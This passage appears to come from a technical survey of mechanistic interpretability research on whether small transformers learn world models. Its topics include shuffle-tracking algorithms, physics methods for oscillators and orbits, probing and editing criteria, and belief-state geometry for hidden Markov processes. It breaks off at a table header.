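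Brinkmann and colleagues explain almost completely how the network handles short paths, but only partly how it handles long ones. On paths too long for the main method, scrubbing the last two layers led to confident mistakes, so those layers do not always perform the climbing step. The analysis covers only edge lists ordered from the leaves up to the root, although the network trained on shuffled lists.

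### Two algorithms for the same shuffles

The networks so far each come from one or a few training runs, and Li, Guo and Andreas found that another run may learn a different algorithm. They trained language models to track three or five objects through 100 shuffles and give the arrangement after each one. Some models learned an *associative* algorithm, which merges neighbouring blocks as in the walker example. Seven doublings of the block length are enough to cover 100 shuffles.

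Others learned a *parity-associative* algorithm. Any shuffle can be done as a series of two-object swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The parity of the whole sequence depends only on how many of its shuffles are odd.

1. Attention heads in the early layers give most weight to the odd shuffles, from which the network computes the parity.
2. The parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, leaving three of six for three objects and 60 of 120 for five.
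3. The network finds the right one among the rest by merging blocks, as in the associative algorithm.

Probes could decode the parity from early layers in the parity-associative models, but only from the final layer, or not at all, in the associative models. Patching gave consistent results. When the researchers restored part of the clean run in the middle layers of a parity-associative model, the model tended to produce arrangements with the wrong parity, as the algorithm predicts.

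The two kinds of model also failed differently on longer inputs. Both stayed accurate up to roughly the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly. In the associative models, the arrangement and its parity became unreliable at the same length, while in the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the full arrangement. The associative models generally performed better on long sequences.

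A behavioural test can therefore distinguish these two algorithms, but only if the experimenter scores parity separately. The reason to score it separately came from analysing how the task might be solved. Li, Guo and Andreas later used this test to classify models early in training without inspecting their internals.

Even the order of the training data could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had previously trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Training first on parity alone made models more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

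The paper does not report how much of the models' behaviour either algorithm explains. It emphasises that the expected probing and patching results are necessary for each algorithm but do not prove that a model uses it. The tests did narrow the possibilities, since they found no sign of step-by-step tracking or of a fully parallel method. It is less clear how the parity-associative models carry out step 3. The researchers suspect a brittle method that may rely partly on memorised cases.

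### When accuracy stops improving but the internals do not

Network width can also change a network's internals without much effect on accuracy. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained 475 small transformers by reinforcement learning to sort lists of six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours. The networks had between 2 and 128 dimensions, and the input tokens did not indicate which number was larger.

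In the proposed two-step algorithm, attention at the last position first gives each number a score that reflects its rank. The network then swaps the neighbouring numbers whose scores differ most. The test of the ranking measured the share of number pairs that the attention scores put in the right order, which would be 50 per cent by chance.

For lists of six numbers and the longest training, accuracy was close to 100 per cent at about six dimensions. The ranking kept improving up to about 30 dimensions, a change that accuracy alone would not show. It levelled off at 87 per cent of pairs for lists of six, and at 78 per cent for accurate networks on lists of eight.

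The proposed algorithm does not fully explain how the networks sort. The accurate networks chose the swap with the largest difference in 76 to 77 per cent of cases. They chose one of the top two in more than 90 per cent, but a list of six allows only five swaps, so a random choice would be among the top two 40 per cent of the time. A network that sorts perfectly even though its supposed ranking has 13 per cent of pairs in the wrong order must also use other information. Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether editing the attention scores changed the swaps. Wider networks fit the proposed algorithm better, but narrow networks that sort equally well may use a different method that the researchers did not look for.

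## Testing which method of calculation a network uses: oscillators and orbits

Circuit analysis starts from the parts of a network and works towards a procedure. In physics, researchers can also start from the procedures, because there are several known ways to calculate how a pendulum or a planet will move. They work out which intermediate quantities each method must compute, then look for those quantities in the network's activations.

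An *intermediate* is a quantity that a method needs to get from input to output but that appears in neither. Two methods with the same outputs can have different intermediates. For the walker, the recount needs the total numbers of rights and lefts, while the running counter doesn't need either total.

### Four criteria

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, developed their tests on a simple task, y = wx. Each training sequence had its own value of w, between −0.75 and 0.75, and listed pairs of x and y. The network then received a new x and had to predict y. The obvious method is to work out w from the earlier pairs and multiply it by the new x, which makes w an intermediate in the calculation.

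A network could reach the same prediction by more than one method. Suppose the first pair is x = 0.5 and y = 0.3, and the new x is 0.2. Dividing 0.3 by 0.5 gives w = 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. But a network could also get 0.12 without computing w, by dividing the new x by the old one, which gives 0.4, and multiplying that by the old y.

The paper sets out four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method g with intermediate I on input X:

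1. *Encoding.* A probe can read I from the activations.
2. *Link to accuracy.* Networks that encode I better also predict better.
3. *Explained variance.* Somewhere in the network, I accounts for nearly all the variation in the activations. A *reverse probe*, which predicts the activations from I, measures this.
4. *Editing.* Changing I to I′ in the activations changes the output from g(X, I) to g(X, I′).

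The researchers applied the criteria to 25 transformers, with one to five layers and running vectors of 2 to 32 numbers. A network might store a function of w instead of w itself, so their probe searched for any polynomial in w that a weighted sum of the activations could produce. Most of the larger networks encoded w, a few networks encoded its square, and many of the smaller ones encoded neither. More accurate networks generally had better encodings. In the best networks, the encoding and the predictions improved together as more pairs arrived.

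Editing worked much less often. The researchers used the reverse probe to write w = 0.5 into the activations for every sequence, then divided the network's output by x to see which w it had used. The edit fully worked in only 4 of the 25 networks, partly worked in 5, and failed in 16. In networks that stored the square of w, the outputs matched a mixture of 0.5 and −0.5, as we would expect, because both have the same square.

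Kantamneni and colleagues state the last two criteria as "if and only if" conditions, which is too strong. A network could use w but store it in a small part of the running vector, so that w explained little of the vector's variation. An edit can also fail even when the network uses the quantity being edited, as Brodjian and colleagues found in their versions of Othello. The 16 failures therefore don't show that 16 networks used some other method. The third criterion doesn't involve changing the network, so it can't show that w affects the output.

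### Three ways to move an oscillator forward

The main subject of the paper is the simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Its position x obeys

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

where ẋ is the velocity (also written v), ẍ is the acceleration, ω₀ is the frequency and γ is the strength of the damping. We can also write the equation as a rule for how the pair (x, v) changes: its rate of change is A times the pair, where A is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ).

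The researchers trained another 25 transformers to continue series of positions and velocities. Every series had its own frequency and its own time step Δt, which the network had to infer. In the main experiments there was no damping. The paper considers three numerical methods that such a network might use:

| Method | How it finds the next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Combines several past states with their rates of change | AΔt |
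| Taylor expansion | Adds correction terms AΔt, (AΔt)²/2, (AΔt)³/6 and so on, each applied to the latest state | Powers of AΔt |
| Matrix exponential | Multiplies the latest state by a single matrix, which gives the exact answer | e^(AΔt) |

For an oscillator with frequency 1, time step 0.5, position 1 and velocity 0, AΔt has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The Taylor method starts from (1, 0) and adds (0, −0.5), then (−0.125, 0), then (0, 0.021). Stopping at this third-order term gives (0.875, −0.479).

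The matrix exponential is the sum of the whole infinite series. Without damping, its rows are (cos ω₀Δt, sin ω₀Δt / ω₀) and (−ω₀ sin ω₀Δt, cos ω₀Δt). In the example these are (0.878, 0.479) and (−0.479, 0.878), so the next state is (0.878, −0.479).

The two positions differ by less than 0.003 and the velocities by even less, so a small error in the network's output would hide which method it used. The intermediates are easy to tell apart, because the non-zero entries of the matrix exponential are 0.878 and ±0.479, while those of (AΔt)³, the power that the researchers looked for, are ±0.125.

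At longer time steps, the outputs differ too. With a step of 3, the exact answer is (−0.990, −0.141), but the third-order Taylor method gives (−3.5, 1.5). The training data included steps of up to a full period, about 6.28 at this frequency, so a network that relied on a short Taylor series would have made very large errors. The network's accurate predictions were therefore evidence against that method before anyone inspected the activations.

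#### The evidence for the matrix exponential

The table gives the paper's summary scores, first for an undamped oscillator and then for a damped one, whose swings gradually die away. The highest score for each of the first three criteria is 1. The last row gives the share of networks that still did better than guessing after an edit, which the paper reports only for the undamped case.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
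|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Link to accuracy | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Explained variance | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Success of edits | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

For the edits, the researchers replaced a vector of activations with one that the reverse probe produced from the intermediate alone. A network that can still predict after this must be able to do so using only the information in the intermediate. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks beat a guess, compared with 11 for each rival method, and the errors were about ten times smaller. Beating a guess is a low standard. In a second, more demanding edit, the researchers changed the time step or the frequency, recalculated the intermediate and checked whether the predictions followed the new value. They showed results for two networks,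 and the matrix exponential worked best in both, even though they had chosen one of them because its activations fitted the rival methods unusually well.

Without damping, the matrix exponential scores highest on every criterion, but its rivals also score well above zero. This may be because the intermediates are related, since the matrix exponential is a sum of powers of AΔt and a probe can partly recover those powers from it. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and applied the same probes. The rival intermediates scored about as well as they had in the trained networks, which supports the view that they are by-products of the matrix exponential.

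The paper's list also leaves out at least one exact method. Without damping, the next position is

xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos(ω₀Δt) xₙ − xₙ₋₁

In the example, the previous position was 0.878, so this gives 1.755 × 1 − 0.878 ≈ 0.878. The same formula works for the velocity. The formula's intermediate, 2 cos(ω₀Δt), is the sum of two entries of the matrix exponential, so a probe for the matrix would partly detect this method as well. An edit that changed only the sine entries could distinguish the two methods, because the matrix method uses those entries and the formula does not. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the networks may combine the matrix exponential with other methods. Their evidence clearly favours the matrix exponential over the two rivals they tested, but not over every alternative.

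With damping, the evidence barely distinguishes between the methods. The three intermediates together explain less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. The researchers had shortened the time steps so that the motion wouldn't die out too early, and approximate methods are more accurate over short steps. The researchers suggest that these networks may use a method outside their list.

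Networks trained only on springs that swing as they settle also predicted the motion of springs that return to rest without swinging. The textbook solutions for the two cases use different functions, because only the first involves sines and cosines. A numerical method treats both cases the same way, so the result is evidence that the networks use a numerical method, though it doesn't identify which one.

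### What a single layer of attention can compute

We can sometimes rule out a method by proving that a network's design cannot carry it out. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, did this for transformers with one layer. Their first example was a lightly damped spring whose position the network sees 25 times a second. The exact rule for the next position has the same form as the formula above:

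xₙ₊₁ = a₁xₙ + a₂xₙ₋₁

For a stiff spring, a₁ is about −0.4 and a₂ about −1.0. For one a quarter as stiff, they are about 1.2 and −1.0.

The researchers reduced the transformer to a single attention head, without an MLP or a residual connection. Apart from a constant, its output is

w(α₁xₙ + α₂xₙ₋₁)

where the attention weights α₁ and α₂ are positive and sum to one. The same number w multiplies both terms, so the two coefficients always have the same sign. With a negative w, the head can imitate the stiff spring. No value of w will produce one positive and one negative coefficient, so it cannot imitate the softer spring.

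The trained networks behaved as predicted. For the stiff spring, the network's output had the correct frequency of 7.12 cycles per second. For the softer spring, the output still oscillated but had no clear peak at the true frequency of 3.56. Adding a second head solved the problem, because the two heads can contribute with opposite signs. Restoring the residual connection should also remove the restriction, since it gives the latest position a separate term. The proof therefore doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, but it shows how a network's design can rule out candidate methods.

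The number of past readings a network receives also limits what it can compute. Duthé and colleagues simulated two masses joined by springs, a system whose state consists of two positions and two velocities. When the network received both positions, it could reproduce the system's two frequencies from three past readings. When it received only one mass's position, it needed four.

For more complicated systems, a theorem by Floris Takens implies that if the states lie on a surface of dimension d, 2d + 1 past readings of a single quantity are usually enough to tell them apart. The researchers tested this with the Van der Pol oscillator, whose damping depends on its position. It passes through most positions twice in each cycle, once in each direction. A network given five readings of the position alone developed an internal vector with a different value for each direction. When the researchers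 also supplied the velocity, access to past readings brought no clear advantage.

However, a network can predict well without separating all the states. In another experiment, networks predicted the speed of a fluid at one point behind a cylinder. The flow depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Networks made good one-step predictions whether or not they received this number. Without it, the internal states for different flows overlapped, and reconstructions of the whole flow from the internal state had errors about 70 times larger. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because one network received the Reynolds number directly. But the overlap resembles the merging of Othello boards with the same legal moves, since neither training task required the network to keep the states apart.

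### Kepler's method and Newton's

The history a network receives may also affect which method it learns. Liu and colleagues studied this in *From Kepler to Newton*, starting from the orbit network that had produced nonsensical force laws in Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test. They considered two ways to predict a planet's next position.

The Newtonian method uses the last two positions and the force. For a short time step,

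rₙ₊₁ ≈ 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ + aΔt²

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and a is the acceleration due to gravity, which equals the force per unit of mass. Suppose a planet follows a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, and the time step is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). If it kept moving in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity gives it an acceleration of (−1, 0), which changes the prediction by (−0.04, 0) to (0.980, 0.199). This agrees with the true position to three decimal places.

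The Keplerian method fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues along it. Its intermediate quantities include the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the sun towards the planet's closest approach and is longer for more elongated orbits.

We cannot tell from good predictions alone which method a network uses, because Newton's law produces exactly the ellipses that Kepler described. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) shows that on a circular orbit, a spring of the right strength produces the same motion as gravity, so a network could predict that orbit perfectly with the matrix exponential for an oscillator. Liu and colleagues' simulated orbits ranged from circles to long ellipses, which rules out a spring but still allows both Kepler's method and Newton's.

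#### Repairing the map of space

Both methods require distances, but the network had to learn from data which positions were close together. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Each token had its own random vector at the start of training, so the vectors for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system.

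Liu and colleagues tested how well the released network had learned a map of the coordinates by fitting a linear probe to predict them from the network's vectors. The probe's R² of about 0.86 shows that the network had learned a rough map. But when they used the probe to draw a circular orbit, the points fell into four blurred clusters.

They then trained small transformers on simple waves to find out what produces a better map. Within the range they tested, the remaining error followed

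1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Longer vectors helped only up to about eight numbers. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of extra data also became much smaller in the largest runs, and cutting the bins to 128 improved the map dramatically. But wide bins limit the precision of the predictions.

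Giving the network the coordinates as continuous numbers avoids the problem, because the map is then part of the input. But when the network generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the next input, so small errors build up. In the first attempts, simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target position exact, so that the network learned to recover from imperfect inputs. With the best settings for each approach, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every amount of data tested. Without the noise, bins were more accurate when there was plenty of data, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had preferred them.

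It is less certain that the poor map caused the original failure. In the abstract of the conference version, Liu and colleagues describe spatial smoothness as a requirement for learning any world model. Yet Internò and colleagues could still read the force from the activations when they replicated the original network. A nonlinear probe did better than a linear one in the early layers, but the linear probe improved with depth and was best around the tenth layer. Liu and colleagues measured the map in the input vectors, and later layers can evidently compensate for some of its defects.

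#### Two past points or a hundred

Even after these repairs, networks given a long history of past positions did not represent force precisely. Liu and colleagues therefore varied the number of past positions available to the network, of which Newton's method needs only two.

When the network received a history of two positions, a linear probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse's measurements with an R² of about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Intermediate lengths gave intermediate results. The researchers conclude that a short history leads to a Newtonian world model and a long one to a Keplerian world model.

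The long-history networks predicted the orbits more accurately, even though the other networks represented force more precisely. Liu and colleagues attribute the greater accuracy to the Keplerian method's resistance to noise, since an error in one position matters less when a network can use a hundred.

The paper argues that a network which only fits curves lacks scientific understanding, and speculates, without testing the idea, that a force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Liu is more permissive in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper. He points out that people can predict the path of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and argues that a Keplerian network also has a valid world model. He suggests that training on more varied tasks might favour Newton's method, because ellipses don't help with predicting chaotic motion.

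### Does a readable force mean that the network calculates it?

The contrast between the two kinds of network is clear, but the evidence about their methods comes entirely from linear probes. It addresses the first of the four criteria and barely addresses the others. Liu and colleagues also did not report the same probes for an untrained network, which matters here because force is such a simple function of position.

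In the simulations, the sun's position and mass are fixed, so the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's current position. An untrained network also receives that position, and its random nonlinear units compute many different curved functions of it, which a probe can combine to approximate the force. With only two positions in the input, the units respond to just four numbers, but if there are a hundred, attention mixes in many other positions. That could make the force harder for a probe to read, whether or not the network has learned anything.

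The ellipse results have a similar problem. A planet's average position over a full orbit lies on the far side of the sun from its closest approach, so it points in exactly the opposite direction to the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. An untrained network usually spreads its attention almost evenly, so it computes something close to this average. A hundred positions cover at least one full orbit of every planet in the dataset, while two cover only a small part of one. Some of the advantage of the long history could therefore be present before training.

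An untrained network would probably not match the highest scores, though. The force in these simulations varies more than a thousandfold, from about 0.08 at the farthest point of the largest orbits to 100 at the closest point of the smallest. Random units are unlikely to fit such a steep curve with an R² of 0.999.

Experiments in other fields show that comparing a trained network with an untrained one can give very different results. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) made this comparison for a network that designs molecules. Only the trained network could design good molecules, but linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on it and 0.581 on the untrained copy, so the probes didn't detect what it had learned. *RigidBench* (2026) probed a video generator for the positions of moving objects. An untrained version came close to the trained one at one stage of generation but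 was clearly worse at the others. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) trained a small recurrent network with an added objective that rewarded readable features. Features of the world that were not part of the training objective became easier to read than in an untrained network only when the added objective was given the most weight.

Even a large gain over an untrained network would not prove that the trained one calculates with forces. Rearranging the Newtonian formula gives

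a ≈ (rₙ₊₁ − 2rₙ + rₙ₋₁) / Δt²

The acceleration is therefore close to a weighted sum of the next position and the last two. If a network predicts the next position accurately and still has the last two in its running vector, a linear probe can read the force, whatever method produced the prediction. This can't account for the probe's whole score, because the formula becomes inaccurate when a planet passes close to the sun, where a step of 0.2 is too long. A probe fitted directly to the three positions would show how much of the score the formula explains.

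Editing a network's activations would be a better test of which method it uses. In the circular example, doubling the force encoded in a Newtonian network's activations should move its prediction from (0.980, 0.199) to (0.940, 0.199). The same edit should have little effect on a Keplerian network, but changing the ellipse's measurements in its activations should make its predictions follow the new ellipse.

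## Predicting the internal state from theory: sequences with a known hidden source

Kantamneni and colleagues had to list the methods a network might use to predict an oscillator, and their list left out at least one exact method. When a sequence comes from a known random source, probability theory determines what an ideal predictor should keep track of, so researchers can derive this without listing candidate methods and then look for it in the network.

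### The belief state

At each step, a hidden Markov process emits a token, then stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but never the states. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9. A emits "1" with probability 0.8 and B emits "1" with probability 0.3. Otherwise they emit "0".

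The *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer who knows the rules of the process would assign to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far. Suppose the observer initially considers A and B equally likely, then sees a "1".

1. Bayes' rule weights each state by how readily it produces the token. A gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and B gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of A rises to 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727.
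2. The process may then change state. The probability of A at the next step is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.

The probability of another "1" is therefore 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

One formula covers both steps. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to j. A belief η, written as a row of probabilities, becomes

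η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of the token x. For "1", the matrix has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27), and the formula turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.682, 0.318).

The order of the tokens matters, so counting the ones is not enough. The probability of A is 0.404 after a "1" followed by a "0", but 0.505 after a "0" followed by a "1". Othello is a special case in which the moves determine the board exactly, so the belief state is just the board.

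### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The process stays in the same state with probability 0.9, and each state emits one token 85 per cent of the time. A belief about which state the process is in is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token pulls all the points towards one corner, squeezing the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The three possible tokens produce three copies, and the next token squeezes those again. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

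The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and it received only the tokens, ten at a time. The researchers calculated the correct belief for every possible input and fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to these beliefs. When they applied this map to the activations, the result reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked about as well on the others. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and its errors shrank as the network's predictions improved, so the architecture alone does not explain it. But the study did not test how the network computes its beliefs.

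### How attention builds the beliefs

The exact update is sequential, because each belief depends on the one before. Attention can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, modified the update to respect this limit and compared the result with one-layer transformers trained on many versions of Mess3. Their modified belief after d tokens is

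r = π + Σₛ (πT^{|zₛ} T^{d−s} − π)

Here π is the starting belief. T^{|zₛ} updates it as if the token at position s were the only evidence, and T^{d−s} carries the result forward through the following d−s steps. The sum adds up the shifts in belief that each token would cause on its own.

The same method applies to the two-state process. A single "1" shifts the probability of A by 0.227, from 0.5 to 0.727, and each later step multiplies the shift by 0.8. After two 1s, adding the shifts gives 0.5 + 0.182 + 0.145 = 0.827, while the exact belief is 0.781. After four 1s, the sum exceeds 1, so it can't be a probability. The sum is a reasonable first approximation, but a later part of the network has to correct it.

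For Mess3, each step multiplies the shift by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. The theory therefore predicts that attention to a token n places back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, whatever the token is. The trained networks' attention followed this curve closely. The vectors that attention moved fell into three groups, one per token, which pointed towards the corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the approximate sum but looked quite different from the true beliefs, and the MLP then reshaped it to match them.

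The theory also predicts when this method should fail. If x is greater than 1/3, the multiplier is negative, so a token's influence has to change sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, which also prevented Duthé and colleagues' single head from imitating the softer spring. As predicted, networks with one head formed an incomplete version of the geometry and made worse predictions. Adding a second head solved the problem, as it had for the spring.

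The match is imperfect, and is closest when each state emits its most likely token between 20 and 60 per cent of the time. The vectors for the first two positions in the sequence point opposite to the predicted direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why. They also describe what the MLP does to the fractal without explaining how its neurons do it.

### Does predicting the next token require the whole belief?

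In the two-state process, the probability of another "1" is 0.3 plus half the probability of A. The prediction and the belief therefore determine each other, as they also do in Mess3. A probe that finds the belief in a network trained on either process may only be finding the prediction, which any accurate network has to compute.

Shai and colleagues separated belief states from next-token predictions with a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't change the probabilities for the second, but it does affect the third. The process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. No single layer contained their geometry, but a regression on all the layers together recovered it. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared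 with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

The geometry itself is weaker evidence here than for Mess3. With more than 200 numbers from the combined layers, a regression could put 36 states in almost any arrangement, as long as the network distinguishes them. The result does show that the network distinguishes histories even when the difference between them doesn't affect the next token.

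A recurrent network has only its current state to work from, so if it discards a distinction that doesn't matter now but may matter later, it will eventually make mistakes. A transformer can avoid these mistakes without keeping the distinction in its current state, because attention lets it look back at earlier tokens. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Belief State Transformer* with a source that produces only two sequences, ACA and BCB. The second token is always C, so the network's final vector after the first token can be the same for A and B. At C, attention can retrieve the first token, and the network can predict the third correctly. Every prediction is perfect, but the final vector after the first token doesn't determine the rest of the sequence, so it isn't a belief state.

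Even training a network to predict several tokens ahead does not guarantee that its internal state will keep all the information needed to predict what follows. Hu and colleagues give the example of the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After either D or S, each of the next two tokens is equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts the two tokens separately can therefore treat D and S alike, even though the tokens always match after D and differ after S.

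The next-latent training that Teoh and colleagues tested on taxi rides closes this gap in theory. It requires the final vector, together with the next token, to determine the next final vector. If this holds exactly and every vector gives the right next-token probabilities, one can compute the probability of every possible future from any vector, so the vector must be a belief state. In an ordinary transformer, the information may be spread over several layers or positions in the sequence, so failing to find the belief in the last layer is only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

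Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore does not guarantee a linear representation, and the evidence that trained networks have one comes from experiments.

#### Processes that a language model meets only in its prompt

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models by giving them 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models had not been trained on these processes. Late in the sequences, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs more accurately than the true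 next-token probabilities did.

The researchers also wrote beliefs from another sequence into the last ten positions. This moved the predictions towards those the new beliefs imply, while random beliefs did not. Since a belief contains the next-token prediction, the edit may have worked through that part alone. A further edit left the next-token prediction unchanged and still affected later layers, but the study leaves open whether it alters predictions of tokens further ahead. The models' outputs are also less impressive than the probe scores, since for a typical process Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens.

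### Evidence for a common cause

The theory describes the best predictions for sequences the source produces. It does not determine what a network will do with sequences missing from its training data, because a network can perform perfectly in training whatever it does with them. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studies such cases.

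Their sequences consist of three-token groups, each representing a cause and its two effects. The cause is plus or minus with equal probability, and each effect independently matches it with probability p. The three tokens appear in random order, so the network sometimes receives both effects first and has to infer the cause. With p = 0.8, one plus effect makes a plus cause four times as likely as a minus cause, and two make it 16 times as likely, a probability of 94 per cent. A plus effect and a minus effect cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence from the two effects adds.

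The three contexts had p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each had its own six tokens. The researchers trained 45 networks of 4,051 parameters each. In one context, they never trained the networks to predict the cause after both effects. On these withheld cases, the networks' error was about ten times their overall error but far smaller than a random baseline's, so they had largely transferred the inference from the other contexts.

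The networks do this with a rather indirect method.

1. The vector for each token combines its role (cause, first effect or second effect) with its value. The arrangement is similar in all three contexts.
2. Attention averages the vectors of the tokens seen so far in the group. Two agreeing effects have the same average value as one, so at this point the activations show only whether the evidence favours plus, minus or neither.
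3. The last normalisation step divides the vector by its size. The vectors for the three roles sum to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as the third and points the opposite way. Once two effects have appeared, the vector is therefore smaller, and dividing by its size makes the evidence count for more.

In the withheld context, the vector shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the others, and the networks underestimated the strength of two agreeing effects. The analysis explains this underestimate, which the theory of the ideal observer could not have predicted. It also shows how a probe could mislead. A probe applied after attention could not distinguish one plus from two, but the network's output does.

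Mohammadpour and Franke tested whether the activations work as a belief about the cause by adding evidence to them and measuring the predictions for both the cause and the unseen effect. If p is 0.8 and the probability of a positive cause rises to 0.9, the probability of a positive effect should become 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The networks' two predictions moved together approximately as Bayes' rule requires. Measuring the cause alone would have been a weaker test, because a direction that only raises the score of one token would be enough to pass it.

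### Separate beliefs about separate parts

The size of a belief state grows quickly with the number of parts in the source. Five parts with three states each have 243 combinations, and a belief about all of them takes 242 numbers. If the parts are independent, an observer can instead keep a separate belief about each one, which takes two numbers per part, or ten in total.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a source of this kind. Each of its 432 tokens combined the outputs of all five parts, and nothing in the token revealed the combination. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations fell to about 10, whereas the joint belief would have required 135. Networks with room for the joint belief gave similar results. When the researchers made the parts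 slightly dependent, the networks still learned separate beliefs first, at some loss of accuracy, and added dimensions only later. Each part's belief in these sources corresponds exactly to a prediction of its next output, so the experiment shows how the network arranges the information but can't distinguish beliefs from predictions.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the idea to agents that respond to one another. Each agent is a simple random machine with a memory, and its output is another agent's input. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that an observer who starts with independent beliefs about the agents and sees every message can keep a separate belief about each one without losing information, because the messages account for all the influence of one agent on another.

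For a pair of agents, linear probes recovered the belief about each one with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, which moved the predictions about 98 per cent of the way to the target. The same method did not work well on every process they tried.

In a larger experiment, up to five agents passed messages around a circle. A joint belief about N agents takes up to 9^N − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs take only 8N. For five agents, that is up to 59,048 numbers compared with 40. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions the networks used was within one of the number for separate beliefs. For five agents, the joint belief would have needed 124 dimensions to reach the 95 per cent mark.

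Hiding one agent's messages removes the advantage. If the other agent does something unexpected, the observer can't tell whether that agent's state or a hidden message caused it, so the two beliefs become entangled. In the process that Ehrlich and colleagues used to test this, the ideal belief grows from 8 dimensions to about 22. In the trained networks, the average number of dimensions rose from 16 to 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons. Theory predicts this increase, but 16 is twice what separate beliefs require, so the networks don't store only the ideal beliefs.

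### What an untrained network already contains

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested a simpler description, in which the network moves between a few discrete internal states that correspond to those of the source. The networks were two-layer transformers trained on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. The transition probabilities were always the same, but the tokens revealed the hidden state clearly in the "easy" setting, less clearly in the "medium" setting and hardly at all in the "hard" setting. All 15 networks predicted almost as well as an ideal observer.

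The method sorts the activations into four clusters, matches each cluster to a hidden state, and counts how often the network goes from one cluster to another. The table compares these counts with the true transition probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The shuffled control puts the recovered states in random order.

| Setting | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled | Output change, same-state swap | Output change, different-state swap |
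|---|---|---|---|---|---|
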